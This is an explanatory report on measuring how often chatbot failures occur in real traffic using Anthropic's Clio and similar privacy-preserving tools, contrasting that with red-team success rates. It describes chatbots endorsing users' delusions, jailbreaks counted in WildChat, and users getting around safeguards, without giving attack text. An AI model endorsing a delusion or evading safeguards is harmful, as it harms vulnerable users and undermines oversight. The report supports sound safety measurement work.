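# Measuring how often AI failures occur in real conversations without reading them: Clio and similar systems

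## Why a red-team finding does not tell you how common a failure is

Companies that run AI chatbots can count what happens in their users' conversations without anyone reading them. A language model answers set questions about each conversation and sorts it into a group. Staff see only totals and short descriptions of the groups. The best documented system is Clio, which the AI company Anthropic described in 2024 and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, runs similar tools on its own traffic. Researchers have mostly used these tools to learn what people do with chatbots, such as how many write code or ask for help with an email. They might also show how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, which the standard method of safety testing cannot do.

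In red-teaming, the standard method, testers deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A failure they produce this way is a red-team finding. Production traffic is the conversations real users have with a deployed model.

Suppose testers want to know how a chatbot handles delusions. They write a script in which a user confides, over forty messages, that the neighbours are sending signals through the television. They run it 200 times with small variations, and the model ends up agreeing that the signals are real in 60 runs, a 30% success rate for the testers.

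The example is invented, but real chatbots do fail this way. *DelusionEval* (2026) built 677 test histories from the transcripts of 18 users who reported "delusional spirals" with chatbots, and found that current models still show the behaviours involved. In the logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), for example, chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. That figure describes people whose conversations had already gone wrong. Nobody can work out from it, or from the testers' 30%, how many of a chatbot's users ever encounter the problem.

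### What a success rate leaves out

The share of all conversations that contain this failure is the share that are of the dangerous kind, multiplied by how often the model fails in those. Every conversation the testers ran was of the dangerous kind, so the first factor was 100% in their tests. If one real conversation in 1,000 resembles their script and the model fails in 30% of those, the failure occurs in 300 conversations per million. If only one in 100,000 resembles it, the same failure rate produces three failures per million.

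The 30% is an unreliable estimate even of the second factor. Real users do not follow a script tuned until it works, and a success rate also depends on how many tries the testers allow themselves. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined one published attack in which the researchers drew 392 responses to each harmful request and, in effect, counted the request as a success if any response was bad. If a user who asks once has a 1% chance of getting a bad answer, this method will count the request as a success about 98% of the time, because 1 − 0.99³⁹² is about 0.98.

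In real conversations, too, the jailbreaks that work most reliably are not always the most common. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents about a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for agreeing to release their transcripts. The researchers searched them for seven well-known jailbreaks, which are texts that users copy from the internet to get a model to break its rules. The most effective one worked 71% of the time but occurred only 274 times, for about 195 successes. Another occurred 2,337 times and worked 16% of the time, for about 370 successes. A red team that ranked the two by success rate would have put the one with fewer total successes first.

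Finding nothing is no more informative about users. If testers try 520 prompts and see no harmful answer, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on prompts of that sort is below 0.57%. But as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out, this puts no upper limit at all on the rate in deployment unless one assumes some link between the test prompts and real use. The failures could all sit in a kind of conversation that the test barely contains. Kaur also compared two popular sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real queries, and the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. (Real traffic includes some deliberate attacks too, and Kaur makes no claim about how near the test prompts come to those.)

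Hard prompts can also be a poor guide to whether a failure is becoming more or less common. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using real prompts that had drawn misbehaviour from earlier models. In 13 cases, the true rate of a failure had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The hard prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7 of them, about as well as a coin flip. The researchers also took an ordinary sample of recent conversations and had the new model write the next reply in each, which predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13. The gap is wide, although 13 cases is a small sample.

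Red-teaming is still useful. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers often want only an "existence proof", and one reproduced case is enough to show that a model can endorse a delusion, though it doesn't show how often the model does so.

### Why companies do not simply read the logs

To measure how common a failure is, a company can count how often it occurs in a random sample of its production logs, which record what users typed and what the model answered. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) explains why Anthropic did not want people to do this counting.

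The first reason to avoid reading users' conversations is privacy. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey in which 47.0% of respondents had used ChatGPT for advice on health and wellness, 35.3% for personal finances and 26.7% for mental health support. Strangers should be especially reluctant to read the private messages of someone experiencing delusions. Reading conversations is also bad for the people who do it, because most of the work is repetitive and some of the content is distressing.

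People sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 870,000 people working eight hours a day.

This last argument applies mainly to rare failures, because a sample is enough to estimate a rate. For a common failure, a few thousand conversations would do. But if one message in 50,000 contains the failure, people would have to read about five million messages to find the hundred cases needed to estimate the rate to within about 20% either way.

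The companies therefore use models to read the conversations. Anthropic's Clio summarises and groups conversations, drops any group that comes from too few accounts, and shows analysts the rest. OpenAI also automates the reading. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated pipeline to classify a representative sample of conversations, and a Harvard summary quotes them as saying that no one on the research team saw what users had written. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's researchers used classifiers to detect emotional use in conversations without human review. Anthropic makes an exception when it uses Clio to enforce its policies. It can then trace results back to accounts, and a few authorised staff may read flagged conversations.

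### A share of what?

The aim is to measure prevalence, which is the share of conversations, messages or users in which a defined failure occurs. The result depends heavily on the unit. Suppose each user sends 50 messages in a week, spread over ten conversations, and one user in 1,000 meets the failure once. The rate is then 0.1% of users, 0.01% of conversations and 0.002% of messages. All three figures are correct, so a company could make the failure look rarer by reporting only the rate per message. OpenAI reports more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and 0.1% of a billion would be a million people.

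The measurement period also matters, but only for some units. If the failure affects users at random each week, about 5% of them will have experienced it by the end of a year, while the share of messages stays at 0.002%. If it keeps affecting the same vulnerable people, the yearly share of users stays near 0.1%. The share of messages is the same in both cases, even though they call for quite different responses.

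Some published figures mix units, and Kaur found an example in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Testers used 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each, 1,640 in all. For four prompts, the model gave at least one response worse than a plain refusal, but the testers did not report how many responses were bad in total. The share of prompts with a bad response is 1.2%, while the share of bad responses, which is closer to what a user experiences, could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

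Anyone measuring how common a failure is also has to specify which event they are counting. A user who tries to get a forbidden answer has made an attempt, which succeeds only if the model supplies the answer. Any resulting harm comes later and mostly outside the conversation, where no log records it. In the delusion example, the user is not trying to make the model fail, so a system that looks for people attacking the model would miss every case.

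Last, someone has to choose whose conversations to sample. Before the companies published their own figures, outsiders studied real use through public collections. ShareGPT holds conversations that users chose to share, and LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations. WildChat came later, and *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) records that its extended release runs to July 2025. Researchers still try out their questions on WildChat because they can read it and check the answers, but it represents the public poorly. Zhao and colleagues ran one OpenAI content filter over all three collections, and it flagged 0.16% of user messages in ShareGPT, 3.08% in a sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat. They suspect that anonymity attracts people who want to say things they would avoid on a site that requires an account, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) contains the same warning. Only 3.7%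 of WildChat conversations go beyond ten turns, so a failure that needs forty messages to develop would hardly appear in it.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Even with the right unit and the right sample, the model that reads the conversations makes mistakes. Suppose it checks a million conversations, 100 of which truly contain the failure.

| | Failure present | Failure absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
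| Flagged | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 998,900 | 998,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of conversations without the failure that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 998,900 out of 999,900, or 99.9%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that contain the failure, here 80 out of 1,080, or a little over 7%. Counting flags would therefore give a prevalence of 0.108%, when the true figure is 0.01%. The failure is so rare that even a 0.1% error rate among conversations without it produces far more false flags than true ones.

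Automated filters make both kinds of mistake, missing harmful messages and flagging harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity filters over WildChat. At least one filter flagged 10.46% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the researchers checked messages that only one filter had flagged, most were toxic, so each filter had missed many toxic messages. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a short public account of the system, reports that the company's older safety classifiers sometimes wrongly flagged job seekers asking about their own résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

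A reader who sees a published rate should therefore also ask what the lowest rate the system can detect is, and how many of the flagged conversations did not contain the failure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the floor of its method at about one in 200,000 messages. The failure in the example above, at one in 50,000, is common enough to detect, but one at one in 500,000 would not be. Tamkin and colleagues give no such floor for Clio, but they say that it cannot prove a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding rare ones. People would normally count the wrongly flagged conversations by reading a sample. Anthropic (2026), describing how it let outside researchers use the system, acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read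 the conversations.

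## How Clio turns conversations into counts

A percentage from Clio is hard to interpret without knowing how Clio processed the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues published most of the system's prompts and settings in 2024. They also ran Clio on WildChat and printed six of the conversations beside Clio's summaries and groups, so a reader can follow one conversation through the whole system. In one of the six, a user pasted in a multiple-choice question, with "(1 Point)" still at the end, about which issue the colonists did not have with England.

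### From a transcript to a cluster

An analyst begins with a random sample of conversations. For an overview of ordinary use, Anthropic sampled one million from eight days in October 2024 on Claude.ai, its consumer site, excluding business customers.

The analyst can first narrow the sample with a screener, a cheap model that answers one yes-or-no question about each conversation. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic had a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, judge whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, "even if only loosely". Only conversations that got a yes went on to the next step, and the quiz question about the colonists might well have been one of them.

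Screening out conversations before counting changes the denominator of any later percentage. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. If a screener had first removed all non-political conversations, the same election conversations would have made up about 9% of the remainder.

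Next, Haiku answers a set of questions, called facets, about each conversation. The prompt limits each answer to two sentences and rules out assumptions of good or bad faith, personal details, and all proper nouns. One facet is the user's overall request. For the quiz question, Haiku answered that the user wanted help with multiple-choice questions on the history of the colonies and their relationship with England. This is accurate enough, but it omits "(1 Point)", the one hint that the user was probably taking a graded quiz, and it includes "England" despite the rule against proper nouns. The later steps that group and name conversations use only this summary.

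Another model, all-mpnet-base-v2, turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists, so they are close together when each list is treated as a point in 768-dimensional space. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the points into k groups, or clusters, where the analyst picks k in advance. It starts with k trial centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Different starting centres can lead to different clusters.

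Clio assigns every conversation to exactly one cluster, even if it resembles nothing else in the sample. Tamkin and colleagues say that there are no clear gaps between kinds of conversation, so Clio could just as easily have drawn many of the borders elsewhere.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names each cluster. It is given 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries from other clusters that lie closest to its centre. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, which should fit the cluster's members and distinguish them from their neighbours. The quiz question's cluster was named *Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics*. A name based on 50 summaries is unlikely to reflect anything unusual about a few members. If 1% of a large cluster's summaries mention some failure, the chance that the 50 include any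 of them is about 40%.

A big run produces thousands of clusters, too many to browse, so Clio uses Sonnet to arrange them into a hierarchy. Clio embeds the cluster names and descriptions and groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40. Sonnet proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits it best, and renames each category to match the clusters assigned to it. The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor at each level, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top has 100 in the middle.

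Clio grouped the quiz question under *Create or answer multiple-choice questions on various subjects*, and then grouped that category under *Assist with academic writing, research, and educational content development*. A percentage quoted for the top-level category would therefore include a user who, as far as anyone can tell, did no writing or research. Another of the six users asked why a crew in a Roblox game would want to play ranked matches, and Clio placed that conversation under creating and analysing media content.

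Clio filters the clusters twice before an analyst sees them. It first drops any cluster below the aggregation threshold, a minimum number of conversations and distinct accounts. Sonnet then rates each name and description for privacy, and Clio removes any cluster whose name or description is too specific. The analyst sees only the remaining clusters' names, descriptions and conversation counts. The quiz question is now counted as one conversation in one of those clusters.

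Clio is cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimated a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, including $45 for the small model to read every conversation. At that rate, five million conversations would cost about $2,400. The estimate assumes one facet and fairly short conversations, so a study with more facets or longer conversations would cost more.

### Sampling conversations or sampling replies

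Tamkin and colleagues sampled in two ways. For the overview of ordinary use, they picked conversations at random and gave Clio each one up to its latest turn, so a long conversation was no more likely to be sampled than a short one. For a comparison between languages, they picked Claude's replies at random, kept only the latest when several came from the same conversation, and gave Clio the transcript up to each remaining reply. With the second method, a conversation with forty replies is about twenty times as likely to be sampled as one with two.

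The choice matters a lot for failures that develop slowly, such as the delusion that appears only after forty messages. Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which 900,000 have two replies each and 100,000 have forty. The model endorses a delusion in 10,000 of the long ones. The table gives the share of sampled transcripts that would contain the failure, depending on when it first happens. It assumes a sample small enough that two replies rarely come from the same conversation.

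| Reply in which the failure first occurs | Sampling conversations | Sampling replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1st of 40 | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| 30th of 40 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 40th of 40 | 1.0% | 0.17% |

The long conversations supply 69% of all replies, so sampling replies makes an early failure look about seven times as common as it is per conversation. A very late failure looks rarer than it is, because the transcripts Clio receives end at the sampled reply, which usually comes before the failure.

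Sampling replies measures the share of replies that come at or after a failure. A reader who took that for the share of conversations with the failure could be wrong by a factor of six or seven in either direction. Sampling conversations has a smaller problem. Some conversations are unfinished, so one that goes wrong next week counts today as a conversation without the failure.

### Tallied facets and open-ended clusters

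Only free-text answers need embedding and clustering. When a facet's answer is a number or comes from a fixed list, Clio adds up the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of how many times Claude corrected itself in a conversation. An ordinary program can compute some facets, such as the number of messages the user sent, without a model.

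A categorical classifier is a model that sorts conversations into categories fixed in advance. For example, it might decide whether the assistant agreed with a user's delusion. It judges each conversation independently of the others in the sample, and the total is the number of conversations that got a yes. Anyone with a set of hand-labelled transcripts can check how often the classifier is wrong.

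An open-ended cluster is a group of conversations with similar free-text summaries, so its size depends heavily on how the summaries describe the conversations as well as on how often something happened. Suppose a sample contains 600 conversations in which the assistant endorsed a delusion. The summaries describe some of these as questions about surveillance, some as disputes with neighbours and some as requests for emotional support. K-means might put 240 of them in one cluster, along with 110 conversations about neighbours who really are a nuisance, and scatter the other 360 among clusters whose names do not mention delusions. The analyst would see one relevant cluster of 350 conversations and could not tell that 110 of them did not belong or that the true number was 600.

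The 350 is also unstable. A larger k might split the cluster, and a smaller one might merge it with its neighbours. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, partly because the model words its summaries differently each time. Clio also puts each conversation in only one cluster, although Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If a user gets help with a spreadsheet and then starts talking about signals from the television, the whole conversation may count as spreadsheet help.

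Anthropic therefore recommends categorical classifiers for measuring prevalence and open-ended clusters for learning what each category contains. This seems right, but classifiers, unlike clusters, can only count what someone thought to ask about. In 2024, Anthropic noticed a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on a single topic. The accounts turned out to be working together, but a classifier looking for rule-breaking conversations would have found nothing, because no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

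Clio's interface can also colour each cluster by another facet, for example by the share of its conversations in which Claude refused. Analysts can then see which subjects the refusals come from, and the refusal count itself does not depend on how k-means grouped the conversations.

### Counting what the model did

Counting answers to a question about the user does not measure how often the model fails, even if the count is perfect. Most of the facets that Tamkin and colleagues describe record what the user wanted or what the conversation was about. In the quiz example, the summary of the request would be equally accurate whether the model picked the right answer, picked the wrong one or declined to help, so running the same facet on a billion conversations would not show how often the model gets history questions wrong.

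Clio's summaries of requests can't be used to count refusals, because the model mentions refusals only some of the time. One of the sample answers in Clio's prompt describes a user who asked how to make anthrax and an AI that refused, but the facet doesn't require summaries to include the AI's response.

Clio's safety score has a similar problem. The model rates how concerning a whole conversation is, from 1 to 5, and the description of a 5 includes explicit threats of violence. A conversation in which a user makes such a threat could get a 5 even if Claude responds impeccably. The score helps find conversations that deserve attention, but a high score does not mean that Claude failed.

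In its analysis for the 2026 midterms, Anthropic found requests that violated its election policies in about 0.002% of conversations. This figure measures how often users made such requests, so it would be the same whether Claude refused all of them or complied with all of them.

Clio can count failures only if the facet is about the model's response. Anthropic's 2026 appendix includes one such question, "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?" Anthropic (2026) added another in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. A classifier sorts what Claude produced in each conversation into more than 30 types. Explanations were the most common, at 17% of conversations, and guidance accounted for 11%. These figures describe the model's output but don't show how much of the guidance was bad.

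For the delusion example, a workable facet might be whether the assistant endorsed a delusional belief, with three possible answers: yes, no, and no such belief came up. Without the third answer, the model would have to choose yes or no even when the question doesn't apply. The third answer also lets an analyst measure the two factors behind prevalence separately.

In the earlier example, the failure could have happened in one conversation in 1,000, and it did happen in 30% of those. Given a million conversations, a classifier that made no mistakes would answer "did not come up" for 999,000, "no" for 700 and "yes" for 300. The prevalence is 300 in a million, or 0.03%. The failure rate among conversations where it could have happened is 300 in 1,000, or 30%, which is the figure to compare with a red team's success rate.

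### Privacy layers and withheld settings

Clio's output includes free text, which makes it hard to apply formal guarantees such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the published results. Tamkin and colleagues rely on four layers of protection instead. They instruct the model that summarises conversations to leave out private information. The aggregation threshold removes clusters that come from too few people. They also instruct the model that names the clusters to leave out private information, and the final check removes any cluster whose name or description still contains it.

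To test the layers, they had a model rate text from 5,000 Claude.ai conversations at three stages. A rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 meant that the text could identify a person or a small group, such as a particular company. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries got a 1 or 2. None of the cluster descriptions did, and almost all got a 5.

The drop is large, and most of it comes from the summaries alone. The result for the cluster descriptions is not fully independent, because the model that rated them also performs Clio's final check, and anything it habitually overlooks would pass both. The model classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but Anthropic wrote or selected those examples. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and found that its layers can fail together when someone tries to defeat them.

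These protections apply when Anthropic uses Clio for research. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* separately describes the version for safety work, which runs without the aggregation threshold or the final check.

Anthropic has not published two of the settings that matter most for a count. The first is the values of k, which it withholds because people coordinating abuse across many accounts could use them to work out how much activity would escape notice as a separate cluster. This is understandable, but it means outsiders can't work out how rare a behaviour can be before it stops appearing as its own cluster. The cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster, but that is a budgeting figure and may be far from what Anthropic uses. The second setting is the aggregation threshold, which Tamkin and colleagues describe without giving either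 of its minimums.

### What had changed by 2026

On 24 August 2026, Anthropic added a note to the original announcement by Tamkin and colleagues saying that the system had been renamed Anthropic Insights. The design was largely the same, and the prompts were still substantially those of 2024. Anthropic said that month that Claude answers a fixed set of researcher-written questions about each conversation, and that the tool tallies the multiple-choice and numeric answers and clusters the rest.

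The main change was that outside researchers could ask the questions. In a pilot that began in February, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat first and never saw a Claude user's conversation. The pilot included conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but not from business customers.

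In the pilot, Anthropic's staff also read every cluster name and description before passing them to the researchers. They edited or removed clusters covering between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study. Most of the clusters about misuse went through intact. The exceptions, which a red team would probably find the most interesting, described how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

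Anthropic now merges some small clusters until they are large enough to release, rather than discarding them. A published cluster may therefore combine unrelated activities. Anthropic also plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

Sampling for the Economic Index has changed too. Earlier editions each drew on seven days of conversations, but for the June 2026 edition Anthropic sampled some conversations every day. This matters because use varies over time. Personal conversations make up about 35% of the total on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends, and conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. A failure that mostly affects people asking about their tax returns could therefore look common or rare depending on which week Anthropic sampled.

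Anthropic can now also break results down by geography, which the 2024 version did not support. The midterm figures, for example, cover only the United States.

In the 2024 paper, Tamkin and colleagues specified which models read the conversations and named the clusters. They said they planned to keep moving Clio to the latest models, and in the 2026 appendix Anthropic refers only to "Claude". Newer models probably read conversations better, but error rates measured on the old ones may not apply to them.

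## Tests of Clio against known answers

Anthropic published most of its tests of Clio in 2024, when Clio ran on Claude 3 models, and the error rates below are for those models unless a newer model is named. Tamkin and colleagues had people check samples of Clio's output and ran Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio scored above 90% on most of these tests, but none of them measured how accurately it counts rare failures.

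### Checking the output by hand

Checking a summary requires reading the conversation, which Clio is meant to make unnecessary. Anthropic lets a few employees read conversations for limited purposes, such as auditing its safety systems, and for this test reviewers read 200. Half were randomly sampled from consumer conversations on Claude.ai, and half were conversations whose last turn Anthropic's automated safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful. The reviewers judged whether each summary accurately reflected the conversation. They also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters, across 183 clusters, and 1,094 assignments of clusters to broader categories.

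| What the reviewers judged | Random conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summary reflects the conversation | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster title fits its contents | 99% | 96% |
| Broader category's title fits its contents | 95% | 99% |

Overall, 96% of the summaries were accurate, with 93% accuracy for random conversations and 98% for the other half. Each half had only 100 conversations, so the true figure for random conversations could be from about 86% to 97%, and the difference between the halves could be chance.

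Most of the bad summaries came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests but usually kept the more harmful ones. This helps an analyst count dangerous requests, but it helps less with failures that don't look like harmful requests, such as an assistant agreeing in passing with a delusion.

On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Most of these nearly fit, such as a request to analyse a stock that Clio had put under *analyze business case studies*. Wrong titles on flagged clusters were usually too general about the type of harm, which makes it harder to count one particular harm.

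The 3% covers conversations that were wrongly placed in a cluster. The reviewers did not look for conversations that belonged in a cluster but had ended up elsewhere, so they measured something like precision but not sensitivity. Suppose again that the assistant endorsed a delusion in 600 conversations, and that Clio puts 291 of them in one cluster along with nine that don't belong. That cluster has the same 3% error rate, but its size, 300, is half the true number, and a reviewer could not discover this by reading the conversations in it.

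The reviewers and the model also rated how concerning each of the 200 conversations was, from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.84, where 1 means that both ranked the conversations in the same order and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. Tamkin and colleagues chose this measure because they use the scores only to compare conversations with one another.

A rank correlation does not give a false positive rate. Suppose people would rate 9,000 of 10,000 conversations as a 1, another 900 as a 2, and the last 100 as a 3 or higher. If the model rates everything one point too high, the order hardly changes and the correlation stays close to 1, but the number of conversations rated 3 or higher rises from 100 to 1,000. The choice of sample probably raised the correlation too, since half of the conversations were included only because a safety tool had flagged them. In ordinary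 traffic, most conversations would be near the bottom of the scale, so the raters would have much smaller differences to agree on.

Even so, Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's concern scores as correct when they looked for mistakes in Anthropic's older safety classifiers. Across clusters, the average score and the share of conversations flagged had a correlation of 0.71. In one cluster of roleplay on sensitive themes, the scores were high but the classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations. This comparison is a sensible way to find where a classifier might be failing, but it can't show how many of the other 69% the classifiers should have flagged, because the scores might be wrong too.

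All the accuracy figures for summaries and clusters come from facets about a conversation's topic. Anthropic warned in 2026 that the original tests did not cover facets that require Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, and that nobody should cite the published figures in support of such facets. Deciding whether an assistant endorsed a delusion means judging a model's behaviour, so the 96% and 3% figures don't apply to it.

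### Artificial conversations with known topics

The reviewers checked each step of Clio separately, so they could have missed errors that carry over from one step to the next. To test the steps together, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write a large set of conversations with known topics.

The researchers began with 20 broad categories, such as financial planning and investment. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful, without the usual refusals, proposed narrower topics within each, such as how the S&P 500 has performed compared with other indexes. Claude then wrote users' messages on each topic, varying their length, tone and language, and answered them as if they came from real people. This produced 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. The researchers made another 19,488 in the same way from 18 categories of concerning content, such as illegal drug manufacturing and dangerous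 do-it-yourself medical procedures.

Clio summarised and clustered the conversations as usual. The researchers then gave it the names of the true categories, and it assigned each cluster to the one that fitted best. In the ordinary set, 94% of conversations ended up in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. In the concerning set, accuracy was 84%.

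Tamkin and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. Claude can be evasive about harmful material, which may have made its descriptions too vague to sort. This evasiveness may have also lowered the quality of the test conversations, which Claude wrote. Finally, some of the concerning categories overlap. For example, a conversation about a fringe medical theory could belong under conspiracy theories or pseudoscientific health practices.

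The Clio paper does not test how much each reason contributed. If the test conversations were poor or the categories overlapped, Clio might be more than 84% accurate on real traffic. If Claude describes harmful conversations evasively, Clio would also be less accurate on real harmful conversations. The manual review gives mixed evidence about evasiveness. Summaries of flagged conversations were at least as accurate as the others, which counts against it, but the titles of flagged clusters were sometimes too generic, as evasiveness would make them.

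An analyst looking at real traffic has no list of true categories to give Clio. The researchers therefore also let Clio invent its own categories for the same conversations, and compared these with the true ones by eye. Most of Clio's categories were reasonable. The largest group of conversations about academic cheating went into a category about cheating and avoiding detection, but others went into one about unethical research and falsified results. Many questions about geopolitics went under *explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues*, where an analyst trying to count them would have had no reason to look.

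### Why 94% accuracy does not carry over to rare failures

The categories in the ordinary set contained an average of 974 conversations each. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would have appeared in about two of the set's 19,476 conversations. If Clio had misclassified both, its accuracy would have fallen by only 0.01 percentage points and remained at about 94%.

Mistakes also tend to cancel out in large categories, but not in small ones. Clio misplaced about 1,170 of the ordinary conversations. If these mistakes were spread evenly, a typical category would lose about 58 of its conversations and gain about 58 from elsewhere, so its total would still be correct. A category with only two true members would also gain about 58, making its total 30 times the true number.

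In practice the error would probably vary in larger steps, because Clio assigns whole clusters to categories. The two conversations would most likely be in a cluster about something else, so Clio would count no cases of the failure. If Clio did assign their cluster to the failure's category, it would count every other conversation in the cluster too.

The artificial conversations were probably easier to sort than real ones, because Claude wrote each one about a single narrow topic. In the manual review, summaries went wrong mainly in long conversations with several topics.

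### Counting clusters compared with counting conversations

Real conversations don't come with known answers, but researchers can count the same thing in two ways and check whether the results agree. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, using O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides occupations into nearly 20,000 tasks.

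The direct count started with a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2024. A model removed those that could not relate to any occupational task, and Claude matched each of the rest to a task. The full list of tasks was too long to fit in a prompt, so Claude picked one of 12 broad groups, then a narrower group within it, and then a single task. For the cluster count, Clio grouped about 2.8 million conversations by what the user had asked for, and Claude matched each cluster to a task the same way.

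O\*NET links every task to one or more occupations, and every occupation to a broad category such as Computer and Mathematical Occupations. The researchers compared the two counts at all three levels and repeated the comparison for clusters of several sizes. The table shows the lowest correlation at each level. Pearson correlation compares the shares, so a few very common tasks can dominate it, while Spearman correlation uses only their order.

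| Level of detail | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Broad occupational categories | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Occupations | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Single tasks | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The two methods' results agree closely on the broad kinds of work people bring to Claude, but much less on individual tasks. For tasks, the Spearman correlation is 0.22, so a task's rank in one count only weakly predicts its rank in the other.

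Handa and colleagues conclude that clusters are reliable for broad trends and attribute the disagreement over tasks mostly to O\*NET. Many of its tasks are nearly the same. For example, one is to diagnose and resolve network problems, and another is to perform initial debugging by reviewing configuration files and logs. One conversation can also involve several tasks. The disagreement matters little if it is only about which of two near-duplicates to pick.

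But failures have near-duplicates too. Endorsing a delusion is easy to confuse with comforting someone who has one, and an analyst counting failures has to tell them apart. Most failures that a red team finds are at least as specific as an O\*NET task, and the two counts diverged most at that level of detail.

The samples also differed: the cluster count covered three weeks instead of one, left out conversations that Anthropic's safety systems flagged as abusive, and kept conversations unrelated to work. Some of the disagreement could therefore reflect real differences in traffic. These differences seem unlikely to explain most of it, because the broad categories match well, but they could matter for uncommon tasks.

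Claude did the matching in both counts, so neither is a known answer. The researchers therefore had people check 150 of the direct matches, using conversations that staff could read because users had submitted feedback on them. The reviewers found the broadest label acceptable in 95.3% of cases, the middle one in 91.3% and the single task in 86%.

The researchers ran a similar check on a classifier that sorts conversations into five ways of working with Claude, such as delegating a whole task or asking Claude to check one's own work. People agreed that it had picked the best label in 90.7% of 150 cases. This check is more relevant to counting failures, because the classifier labels what happened in a conversation and not only its topic. However, the researchers acknowledge that users who send feedback may not be typical. A sample of 150 conversations would also almost certainly contain no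 example of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

### Versions built outside Anthropic

Outsiders can't repeat these tests on Claude's traffic, but Anthropic published enough of the method for them to build their own versions. Phylliida (2025) announced OpenClio, an open-source replication, in *Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer*, with results for about 400,000 WildChat conversations processed with Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. *Kura* is another open-source library inspired by Clio. Anyone can open the conversations behind OpenClio's clusters, so measuring its error rate would be fairly easy, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

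In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models the option of ending a conversation. They used OpenClio to help sort the 8,319 WildChat conversations that one model left, and built a list of situations in which models leave. They did not measure OpenClio's accuracy. They were also not fully independent of Anthropic, since Fish worked there and Ensign was in its fellowship programme.

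The most thorough rebuild of Clio is in *Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google Research. They wrote a simplified version because the original code was not public, and ran it on LMSYS-Chat-1M with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used it as a baseline for their own system, which adds differential privacy, and treated its output as a stand-in for the truth, so the comparison can't reveal the simplified Clio's mistakes.

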